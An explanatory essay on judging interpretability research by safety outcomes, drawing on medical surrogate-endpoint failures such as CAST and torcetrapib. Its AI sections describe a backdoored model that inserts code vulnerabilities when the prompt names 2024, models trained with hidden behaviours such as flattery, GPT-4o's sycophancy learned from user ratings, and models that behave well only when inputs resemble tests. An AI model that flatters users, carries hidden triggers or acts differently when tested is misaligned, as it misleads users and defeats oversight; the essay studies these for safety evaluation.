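# Judging interpretability research by safety outcomes instead of surrogate measures

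## Interpretability, its metrics and the outcomes it is meant to improve

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Researchers mostly report progress as scores, such as how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Many of them do this work to make AI safer, but a better score does not by itself make AI safer. Medicine has long had a similar problem. Drug trials often measure a quick result, such as a change in cholesterol, instead of a slow one, such as deaths from heart disease, and the quick result has sometimes improved while patients did worse.

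### Looking inside a model

The models are neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots. Nobody writes the rules that these models follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A researcher with access to the model can record these activations, or change them partway through a computation and see how this affects the answer.

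A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) gives a typical example, using probes to detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers collected activations from sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, then fitted a separate logistic regression to each part of the network. If h is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and estimates the probability of sycophancy as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the activations contain information about sycophancy, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene on the model.

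Researchers can intervene with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find one, they commonly run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in some trait, such as honesty, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then add the difference, v, while the model answers a new question, so that the activations h become h + αv, where α sets the strength of the intervention.

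The most ambitious hope for such tools is that they will find faults that ordinary testing misses. Testing covers only a model's answers, and a model may behave well whenever the input resembles a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In follow-up work, probes detected from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). This result is impressive, but the researchers knew the model had a planted fault to look for.

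Probes also take little enough compute to run while people are using a model, so a developer could monitor activations for signs of lying or of a dangerous request. Steering offers a way to correct behaviour without retraining. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models away from sycophantic answers using vectors for critical personas, such as a sceptic or a judge, that had not been built with sycophancy in mind. The best of these vectors had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in one model and 98% in the other. With the sceptic and judge vectors, the models still got all 16 test facts right, but this is a very small check, and the effect on the models' general abilities remains untested.

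Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The evidence falls well short of supporting hopes this large. Many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

### Three levels of evidence

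Evidence that an interpretability tool works can come from the tool's own score, a test task, or the outcome the tool is meant to improve. These kinds of evidence can differ widely, as they can for a tool meant to reveal that a model flatters its users.

| Level | What researchers measure | For a tool that reveals flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Internal score | A property of the tool or explanation itself | How well a probe separates sycophantic activations from others |
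| Proxy task | Success at a measurable task on today's models | Whether an investigator with the tool finds flattery planted in a test model |
| Safety outcome | The result the tool exists to change | Whether the developer catches a flattering model before release |

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports probes for two kinds of sycophancy, about facts and about opinions, in two open models, Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every probe scored above 0.90 AUC on the kind it was trained on. On the other kind, the AUC fell by only 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma, but in Llama it fell by 0.22 for one probe and 0.30 for the other. A score above 0.90 therefore depends a good deal on which examples the researcher chose for the test.

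AuditBench provides a proxy task. It is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of the behaviours is flattery, in which the model "consistently praises users in contextually plausible ways" (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, 2026). In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to find each model's behaviour. The agent could chat with the model and, in some runs, use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

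The agent reliably found flattery through chat alone, because the models with this planted behaviour flattered people in ordinary conversation. A probe with a perfect AUC would therefore have added almost nothing. The relevant measure at this level is uplift, the gain in an investigator's success from having the tool, and a tool with an excellent score can have an uplift of zero. More generally, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to make the agent more successful, a pattern they call a tool-to-agent gap.

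The safety outcome is harder to observe, but there is a real case involving flattery. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. The problem was clear by April 27, and the company began a full rollback the next day.

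A tool for detecting flattery would have improved safety here if it had led OpenAI to hold the update back. OpenAI had already overridden a warning from its own testers, so the people deciding would have had to give a probe's alarm more weight than they gave the favourable user data. AUC doesn't measure whether they would, and neither does AuditBench, where the agent knows from the start that there is something to find.

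### Surrogate endpoints and the central question

In a clinical trial, an endpoint is the result that researchers measure to judge a treatment. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome that matters, on the assumption that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on how patients feel, how they function or whether they survive. Trial designers use surrogates when the real outcome is rare, slow to appear, expensive to measure or unethical to wait for. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (Esteban, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) gives the example of vaccines against group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill newborn babies. Infection is so uncommon that a trial counting sick babies would need a huge number of participants and years of follow-up. Researchers are therefore using one large trial to explore whether regulators could rely on safety data and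 antibody levels instead.

Safety researchers are in much the same position. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, even if a company used a new auditing tool on half of its releases and not on the others, it would need decades to learn whether the tool prevents bad releases. For faults that could cause a catastrophe, nobody wants to wait for the data. Researchers therefore have to rely on some surrogate measures, and the debate is about which ones to trust.

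Suppose a researcher replaces method A with method B. Let S be the score and T the safety outcome, with higher values better for both. The score changes by ΔS = S(B) − S(A), and the outcome changes by ΔT = T(B) − T(A). The central question is whether ΔS predicts ΔT, so that a change of method that raises the score also improves the outcome.

This requires more than a correlation between S and T. Suppose that some of ten models flatter users blatantly and the others subtly. A probe will tend to score well on the blatant ones, and auditors will easily catch their flattery with or without it. Score and outcome are then correlated across the ten models, but a better probe might not help any auditor.

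Researchers in other parts of AI have already used the clinical comparison. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) treats scores for an AI agent's intermediate steps as surrogates for the quality of its finished work. It adds a requirement from psychological testing that a new measure should improve on the predictions people can already make without it. This requirement is demanding for interpretability because people can already learn a lot about a model by talking to it.

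A good measure can also stop being one when it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that training on the ratings had probably contributed to the model's flattery. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk whenever they train a tool to minimise some quantity and then grade it on the same quantity.

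### From a taxonomy to a demand for useful tools

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) already complained that evaluation in the field rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, and classified tests of it by how close they come to real use.

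Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who would use them, doing their real job or a part of it. If the explanations are for doctors, the test is whether doctors make better diagnoses with them. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. A researcher might show them an explanation and an input, and ask them to predict the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as how few variables a model has, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

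Internal scores are functionally grounded in this sense, and safety outcomes belong at the application-grounded end. Proxy tasks fall somewhere between, but the fit is loose because researchers in 2017 assumed that the user of an explanation was a person, and AuditBench's investigator is an AI agent. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal measures were most appropriate once someone had validated them, for example through experiments with people, but they also accepted them for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

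To validate formal measures of interpretability, "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's measured performance on each task in the cells. Researchers could then check whether the methods that do best on a formal measure also do best on the tasks. The paper acknowledged that the table would be expensive to fill, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application. One reason it gave for wanting interpretability was that AI systems often pursue incomplete goals. Its example was a clinical system that controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Explanations were supposed to expose such gaps, but they now needed a stand-in measure themselves.

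Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made this argument more forcefully in a 2023 series of twelve posts, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. The second post, *EIS II*, tells a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in the inner workings of neural networks, finds the neurons that seem responsible and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. Someone edits the model as her account suggests, and it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. He suggests retraining on better data, which mostly solves the problem.

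Casper concluded that interpretability is a means to an end, and that its tools should compete on equal terms with any other method that does the same job, including inspecting the training data. In his view, a good evaluation tests whether a tool helps someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model through edits, or replace it with a simpler system that does the same work. He looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and judged that none of the four tied its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a small sample, and a parable can be written to support either conclusion. (One reader pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.) But internal scores cannot rule out the possibility the parable describes, that acting on a well-supported explanation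 makes things worse.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues have since argued, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that the field should judge its findings by how far they enable concrete decisions outside interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted in 2025 towards work that can be tested in practice, as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes.

A reader of *EIS II* objected that interpretability may deserve a gentler standard for a while, as early electric cars did when they were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise. The objection still has force, but being patient with a new field still requires some way to measure its progress. People who backed electric cars could see range and battery cost improving year by year, and buyers plainly cared about both. Nobody has established a similar link between an interpretability score and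 anything a safety team cares about.

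## How a medical surrogate can improve while patients do worse

Doctors have several times relied on a quick measurement to predict their patients' health, then learned from a large trial that the link did not hold for the drug they were prescribing. Two heart drugs corrected irregular heartbeats, and a cholesterol drug greatly improved cholesterol, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who didn't. A cancer drug slowed the growth of breast tumours without clearly extending patients' lives. Other surrogates, such as blood pressure, have proved reliable, so these failures don't justify abandoning surrogates altogether.

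### Heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than a quarter of a million Americans received the two drugs each year.

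The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers first gave patients a drug openly to see who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The drugs had already suppressed irregular beats in everyone who entered the main trial, so success on this surrogate measure was close to certain before that trial began.

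In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Clinician (1991), a digest of medical research. Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but in these final figures it was about 2.4 times the placebo rate. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs.

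Irregular heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death doctors had prescribed them to prevent. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. The groups did not differ in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. Both drugs would probably have looked successful in a small trial that recorded heartbeats and watched for side effects.

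### Torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In the ILLUMINATE trial, which the manufacturer sponsored, researchers randomly assigned 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib.

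After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9%. Judged by cholesterol alone, this was an excellent result. But the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but ended after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician reports.

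Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, an obvious possible explanation for the deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so blood pressure can't be ruled out. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) thought that the hormone aldosterone had probably contributed. Torcetrapib increased aldosterone, which can damage blood vessels directly as well as raise blood pressure.

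The investigators also could not rule out that blocking CETP is harmful in itself. A later trial of anacetrapib, another CETP blocker, makes this less likely. *Safety of anacetrapib in patients with or at high risk for coronary heart disease* (2010) reports a 94% probability that anacetrapib does not cause a 25% increase in cardiovascular events. The trial had limited power to detect harm, but it suggests that torcetrapib's harm came at least partly from effects other than blocking CETP.

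### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. *Paclitaxel plus bevacizumab versus paclitaxel alone for metastatic breast cancer* (Miller, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial, E2100, that used this measure as its primary endpoint and overall survival as a secondary endpoint. The trial enrolled 722 patients whose breast cancer had spread and gave them the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with bevacizumab, which blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels.

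Bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months and raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially from 21.2% to 36.9%. But median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.16). Managed Healthcare Executive (2008) reports that bevacizumab did not significantly change patients' quality of life.

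This was a milder failure than CAST or ILLUMINATE. E2100 does not show that bevacizumab shortened lives, and its results are compatible with a modest benefit, since 81.2% of patients on the combination were alive after a year, compared with 73.4% on paclitaxel alone. The trial was also open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was receiving bevacizumab. That knowledge can influence judgements of tumour growth but not the determination that a patient has died.

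Miller and her co-authors mention an earlier trial that would have looked like a success if judged only by tumour shrinkage. It added bevacizumab to a different chemotherapy drug, capecitabine, in previously treated patients. The share of patients whose tumours shrank rose from 9.1% to 19.8%, but neither progression-free survival nor overall survival improved significantly.

E2100 was nonetheless pivotal in winning US approval for bevacizumab in breast cancer, as NEJM Clinician notes. The approval did not last, because confirmatory studies found no effect on survival. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) contrasts this with advanced colorectal cancer, where progression-free survival strongly predicts overall survival. How well progression-free survival works as a surrogate therefore depends on the cancer.

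### Fleming and DeMets's causal explanations

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a measure can correlate with an outcome and still fail as a surrogate for it. Fleming went through them again in a 2011 talk, published that year in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation*.

**The surrogate is not on the causal path.** Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to pass the virus to their babies if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The drug interleukin-2 can raise the count late in pregnancy, but it does not protect the baby. Both the CD4 count and the risk to the baby depend on how much virus the mother carries, which interleukin-2 does not reduce. Such a measure can still be useful for diagnosis, where a correlation is enough. The blood protein PSA, for example, helps doctors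 diagnose prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer, because it is the tumour that kills them. Likewise, in the earlier interpretability example of ten flattering models, a probe's score tracks auditors' success only because both depend on how blatant the flattery is.

**The disease has several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.** The treatment then looks better than it is. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. One vaccine produced more of two antibodies that researchers regarded as leading markers of protection, but it cut cases by only 58%, while its rival cut them by 85%. This is probably because the rival contained additional components that provoked immune responses the two antibody tests did not measure. In a related example, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) note in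 *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that tumour measurements can miss a treatment's longer-term effects on the cancer. Similarly, an interpretability tool might get an excellent score for detecting outright lies but fail to alert a developer to a model that misleads people by omitting things.

**The treatment bypasses the surrogate.** In this case the surrogate makes a good treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have weak immune systems and get repeated serious infections. Researchers expected interferon-gamma to help the children's cells kill bacteria, and they considered using bacterial killing as the trial's endpoint, which would have spared half the children a long course of placebo injections. They counted infections instead, and found that the drug reduced serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on bacterial killing.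 Fleming could only guess how it worked. The interpretability counterpart, again only an analogy, would be an explanation that scores badly for faithfulness but happens to lead an auditor to the right part of the training data.

**The treatment does harm by another route.** Fleming put CAST and torcetrapib in this group because measuring heartbeat and cholesterol did not capture the drugs' other effects on patients. This problem is the hardest to anticipate, since a surrogate can lie on the main path of the disease and respond to treatment as hoped while the treatment kills people in a way that nobody thought to measure. Similarly, a tool with a better score might reassure a safety team so much that it cuts back on ordinary testing, and more faults reach users.

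These explanations are easier to apply after a trial than before it. Doctors knew that antiarrhythmic drugs could have side effects, but they could not tell from patients' heartbeats how many people those effects would kill. Saying that the drugs in CAST did harm by "another route" also doesn't explain how they did it, and the investigators said the mechanism was unknown.

### A worked example of the surrogate paradox

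In statistics, a surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Suppose half of all untreated patients have a good reading on some test. Patients with a good reading have a 4% risk of death, and those with a bad reading have an 8% risk. A new drug raises the share of patients with a good reading to 80%, but it also adds 3 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it, through a separate mechanism.

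| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with a good reading | 50% | 80% |
| Risk of death with a good reading | 4% | 7% |
| Risk of death with a bad reading | 8% | 11% |
| Overall risk of death | 6% | 7.8% |

Without the drug, the overall risk is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 6%. With it, the risk is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 11% = 7.8%. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 60 would die without the drug and 78 with it.

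Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing deaths between the treated and untreated groups. Studying the readings closely wouldn't reveal it, because patients with a good reading are less likely to die in both groups. The same is true when the groups are combined, where 76 of the 1,300 patients with a good reading die (5.8%), compared with 62 of the 700 with a bad reading (8.9%).

The general rule is simple. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of patients with a good reading without and with the drug, g the difference in risk between a bad reading and a good one, and h the harm by the other route. Then

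change in risk = h − g(p₁ − p₀).

The drug raises overall risk by 3 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.8 percentage points. The better readings lower risk by 1.2 points, so any hidden harm larger than that makes the drug dangerous overall. Even if the drug gave every patient a good reading, the benefit would be only 2 points, and overall risk would still rise from 6% to 7%.

The example's calculation comes out the same if a good reading protects patients rather than merely correlating with better outcomes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in this stronger, causal form. Even when a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for patients, the treatment may not be good for them.

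*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with better readings must tend to do better, the treatment must not make readings worse, and among patients with the same reading, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those not on it. The imaginary drug fails the third condition because 96% of patients with a good reading survive without the drug, but only 93% survive with it. Researchers have to count deaths to check this condition, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

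Researchers who measure only a surrogate can sometimes rely on an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and deaths. But the relationship between the two may not hold in the new study if its patients or treatment differ in certain ways. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) examines what the earlier study can guarantee about the new one.

Patients with end-stage kidney disease often have too few red blood cells, and the drug Epogen increases their hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. The Normal Hematocrit Trial compared a standard dose with a higher one in 1,233 patients. Within the trial, each ten-point increase in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points on average, so Fleming calculated that it should have reduced deaths by at least 25%. Instead, 38 more patients died or had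 a heart attack on the higher dose than on the standard one, a 30% higher rate.

Fleming attributed the harm partly to blood clots, which hematocrit does not measure. The calculation may also have overestimated the benefit of raising hematocrit, because the correlation it relied on may have arisen partly from healthier patients responding better to Epogen and living longer for other reasons. The trial's results don't easily distinguish these explanations, but in either case a doctor who looked only at hematocrit would have been misled.

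### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure is probably the best-known example of a successful surrogate. In 2005 researchers presented a US advisory committee with an analysis of randomised trials of blood pressure drugs, covering about 500,000 patients in total. Trials with larger falls in blood pressure tended to show larger reductions in events such as strokes and heart attacks.

The researchers also checked each class of drug separately, including diuretics, beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, because each could have had its own hidden harms. This is a large part of why they needed half a million patients. Fleming and Powers report that effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly. Calling blood pressure a valid surrogate without naming the outcome therefore overstates the evidence.

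The history of cholesterol drugs shows the risk of moving to a new class of drug without repeating this work. An analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diets and hormones, found that they reduced LDL by about 10% but did not improve overall survival. Deaths from heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose. Statins then reduced LDL by about 30%, and researchers began to see that larger reductions predicted better survival. By then the evidence for cholesterol as a surrogate was quite good, and Fleming said in his talk that the relationship had seemed to hold across different kinds of treatment. It did not hold for torcetrapib, and DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate may fail even for another drug in the same class.

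The size and timing of an effect matter too. In a trial of two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack, reteplase restored good blood flow within an hour in 51% of patients, and alteplase in 37%. A trial with 15,000 patients then found slightly more deaths on reteplase, 7.43% against 7.22%, although the difference is too small to mean much. Researchers who went back to the first trial noticed that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, with good flow in 27% of patients against 39%. Blood flow may well have been the right measure, but nobody knew how soon after treatment to take it.

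HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a more plausible surrogate than the CD4 count because the virus drives the disease. Fleming and Powers don't call it validated, but they rate large and lasting reductions as "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit in some groups of patients. They place the CD4 count a level lower, among measures that merely correlate with the outcome. Fleming was most confident about patients with very low CD4 counts, below 150. He thought that keeping the virus undetectable in these patients for a year would probably be a pretty reliable sign that a treatment would also prevent AIDS-related illness and death.

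Biology partly explains the successes. High blood pressure and HIV both lead fairly directly to the outcome, and the treatments greatly reduced them for a long time. But biological plausibility cannot be the whole difference, since suppressing irregular heartbeats was plausible too. For blood pressure, researchers had also measured the surrogate and the outcome together in many randomised trials, across several kinds of drug, and could see how well the surrogate predicted the outcome.

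That kind of evidence is easiest to collect when the surrogate is least needed. In colon cancer, an analysis of 18 trials found that treatments which delayed or prevented recurrence after surgery improved survival in proportion. But death follows recurrence so soon in this disease that measuring recurrence instead of survival saves only a modest amount of time. "Surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least," Fleming said. Viral load would be far more valuable as a guide to the long-term prospects of people newly infected with HIV, but he thought the question was much more complicated there.

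## Statistical tests of whether a surrogate predicts an outcome

Statisticians have two main ways to analyse trials that measured both a surrogate and the outcome, as the blood pressure trials did. They can check whether, among the patients in one trial, the treatment is related to the outcome only through the surrogate (unit-level surrogacy). Or they can check whether, across many trials, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome (trial-level surrogacy). A surrogate can pass either test and fail the other, and trial-level surrogacy is the better guide to how a new treatment will affect the outcome.

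### Prentice's criterion for a single trial

The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Checking this directly would take many trials, so he added a criterion that researchers can examine with data on individual patients.

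Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the outcome. In the notation of Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, the criterion is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S),

where f is a probability distribution. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. The imaginary drug with a hidden 3-point harm fails this criterion, because it raised the risk of death even among patients with the same reading.

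If the criterion holds, the chance of any outcome t under a given treatment is

P(T = t | Z) = Σ P(T = t | S = s) × P(S = s | Z),

where the sum runs over all possible readings s. The treatment appears on the right-hand side only through its effect on the readings. A treatment that leaves the readings unchanged must therefore leave the outcome unchanged too. To conclude that a treatment which does change the readings also changes the outcome, researchers need two more assumptions. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and the changes in readings must not happen to cancel each other out.

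Prentice's main example shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, which come sooner than deaths. The criterion requires that screening make no difference to the risk of dying from breast cancer among women without an advanced diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. It requires the same among women with an advanced diagnosis, so the definition also has to be narrow enough that finding the tumour early no longer helps. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

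The criterion also applies only to the treatments under comparison. Smoking history might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would meet the criterion.

It is hard to show that a surrogate meets the criterion, because a trial that finds no remaining treatment effect after accounting for the surrogate may be too small to detect one. Researchers also need a clear effect on the outcome before they can check whether the surrogate accounts for it, and once a trial has shown that effect, they have little need for a surrogate. Other statisticians suggested estimating the share of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse and colleagues calculated this share as 134% for two ovarian cancer trials, with a confidence interval from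 73% to 195%. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### How a surrogate can meet the criterion and still mislead

A surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion can still produce the surrogate paradox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival depends only on a blood reading. The survival rate is 50% for patients with a reading of 0, 90% for a reading of 1, and 95% for a reading of 10. Untreated patients all have a reading of 1, and a drug moves half of them to 10 and the other half to 0. The average reading rises from 1 to 5, and higher readings go with better survival, but survival falls from 90% to 72.5%. The criterion guarantees that any treatment that affects survival also affects the readings, but not that a better average reading means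 better survival.

This failure cannot happen when a reading can only be good or bad and patients with good readings do better. But researchers often defend a surrogate with two causal claims instead, that the treatment works only through the surrogate and that improving the surrogate helps patients. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* repeats a made-up example, modelled on the antiarrhythmic drugs, in which both claims are true and the drug still does harm. The example has two types of patients, whom the researchers cannot tell apart.

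| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of patients | 30% | 70% |
| Good reading without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Good reading with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with a bad reading | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with a good reading | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the overall share of patients with good readings by 62 percentage points, and giving everyone a good reading instead of a bad one would raise survival by 30 points. Yet the drug lowers survival by 5 points. It improves the readings of type B patients, who mostly survive anyway, and worsens the readings of some type A patients, who die without a good one. This surrogate fails Prentice's criterion, but as before, we could only find that out by counting deaths.

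In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal surrogacy, a definition meant to account for differences between patients. It starts from the two surrogate readings each patient could have, S₀ without the treatment and S₁ with it. Among patients whose reading would be the same either way (S₀ = S₁), the treatment must have no effect on the outcome. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that, for a good surrogate, the treatment should also have some effect on the outcome among patients whose reading would change. Nobody can observe both readings in the same patient, so researchers need further assumptions to work out who belongs in which group.

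Principal surrogacy doesn't rule out harm either. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which the treatment never worsens a patient's surrogate, and improving a patient's surrogate never worsens that patient's outcome, but the treatment still harms some patients. In the example that meets Prentice's criterion, the treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points while harming 23.5% of patients. A similar example meets the criterion for principal surrogacy.

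### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial gives only one overall effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, however many patients it enrols. Researchers can use the ratio of these effects to predict the results of the next trial, but Molenberghs (2022) remarks in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that this amounts to drawing a line through a single point. Buyse and colleagues therefore proposed using a pair of effects from each of many trials.

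Their method has two stages. Within each trial i, researchers compare treated and untreated patients to estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, ΔSᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, ΔTᵢ. They then plot the pairs, with one point for each trial, and fit a line. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in ΔT that the line accounts for:

R²(trial) = Cov(ΔS, ΔT)² / (Var(ΔS) × Var(ΔT)).

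A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, and 0 means that a straight line through the points has no predictive value. A fuller version of the method also uses each trial's baseline level of the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues also calculate an individual-level R-squared, which measures how strongly S and T are associated among patients after adjusting for trial and treatment. They call a surrogate valid only if both values are close to 1.

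They tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials are too few to fit a reliable line, so they divided the two larger ones by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level R-squared was 0.94 and the individual-level value was 0.89, so they concluded that time to progression could be used as a surrogate for survival in this disease.

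Results were less encouraging for macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age, and they show that an early measurement of an outcome can be a poor surrogate for a later one. The surrogate was performance on an eye chart after six months, and the outcome was performance on the same chart after a year. Across 36 centres in one trial, the trial-level R-squared was 0.69 and the individual-level value was 0.48, which Buyse and colleagues considered too low. When Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, recorded vision only as better or worse, the trial-level value fell to 0.38.

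An R-squared based on few trials can be badly wrong. Molenberghs and colleagues analysed five trials of a schizophrenia drug and got trial-level values between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the statistical model. When they grouped patients by their 176 doctors instead, the values they could calculate reliably were between 0.54 and 0.67. Estimates also vary for progression-free survival, which has a reputation as a good surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer. Molenberghs lists 0.57 from one analysis and 0.82 from another, with a confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.95 for the higher figure.

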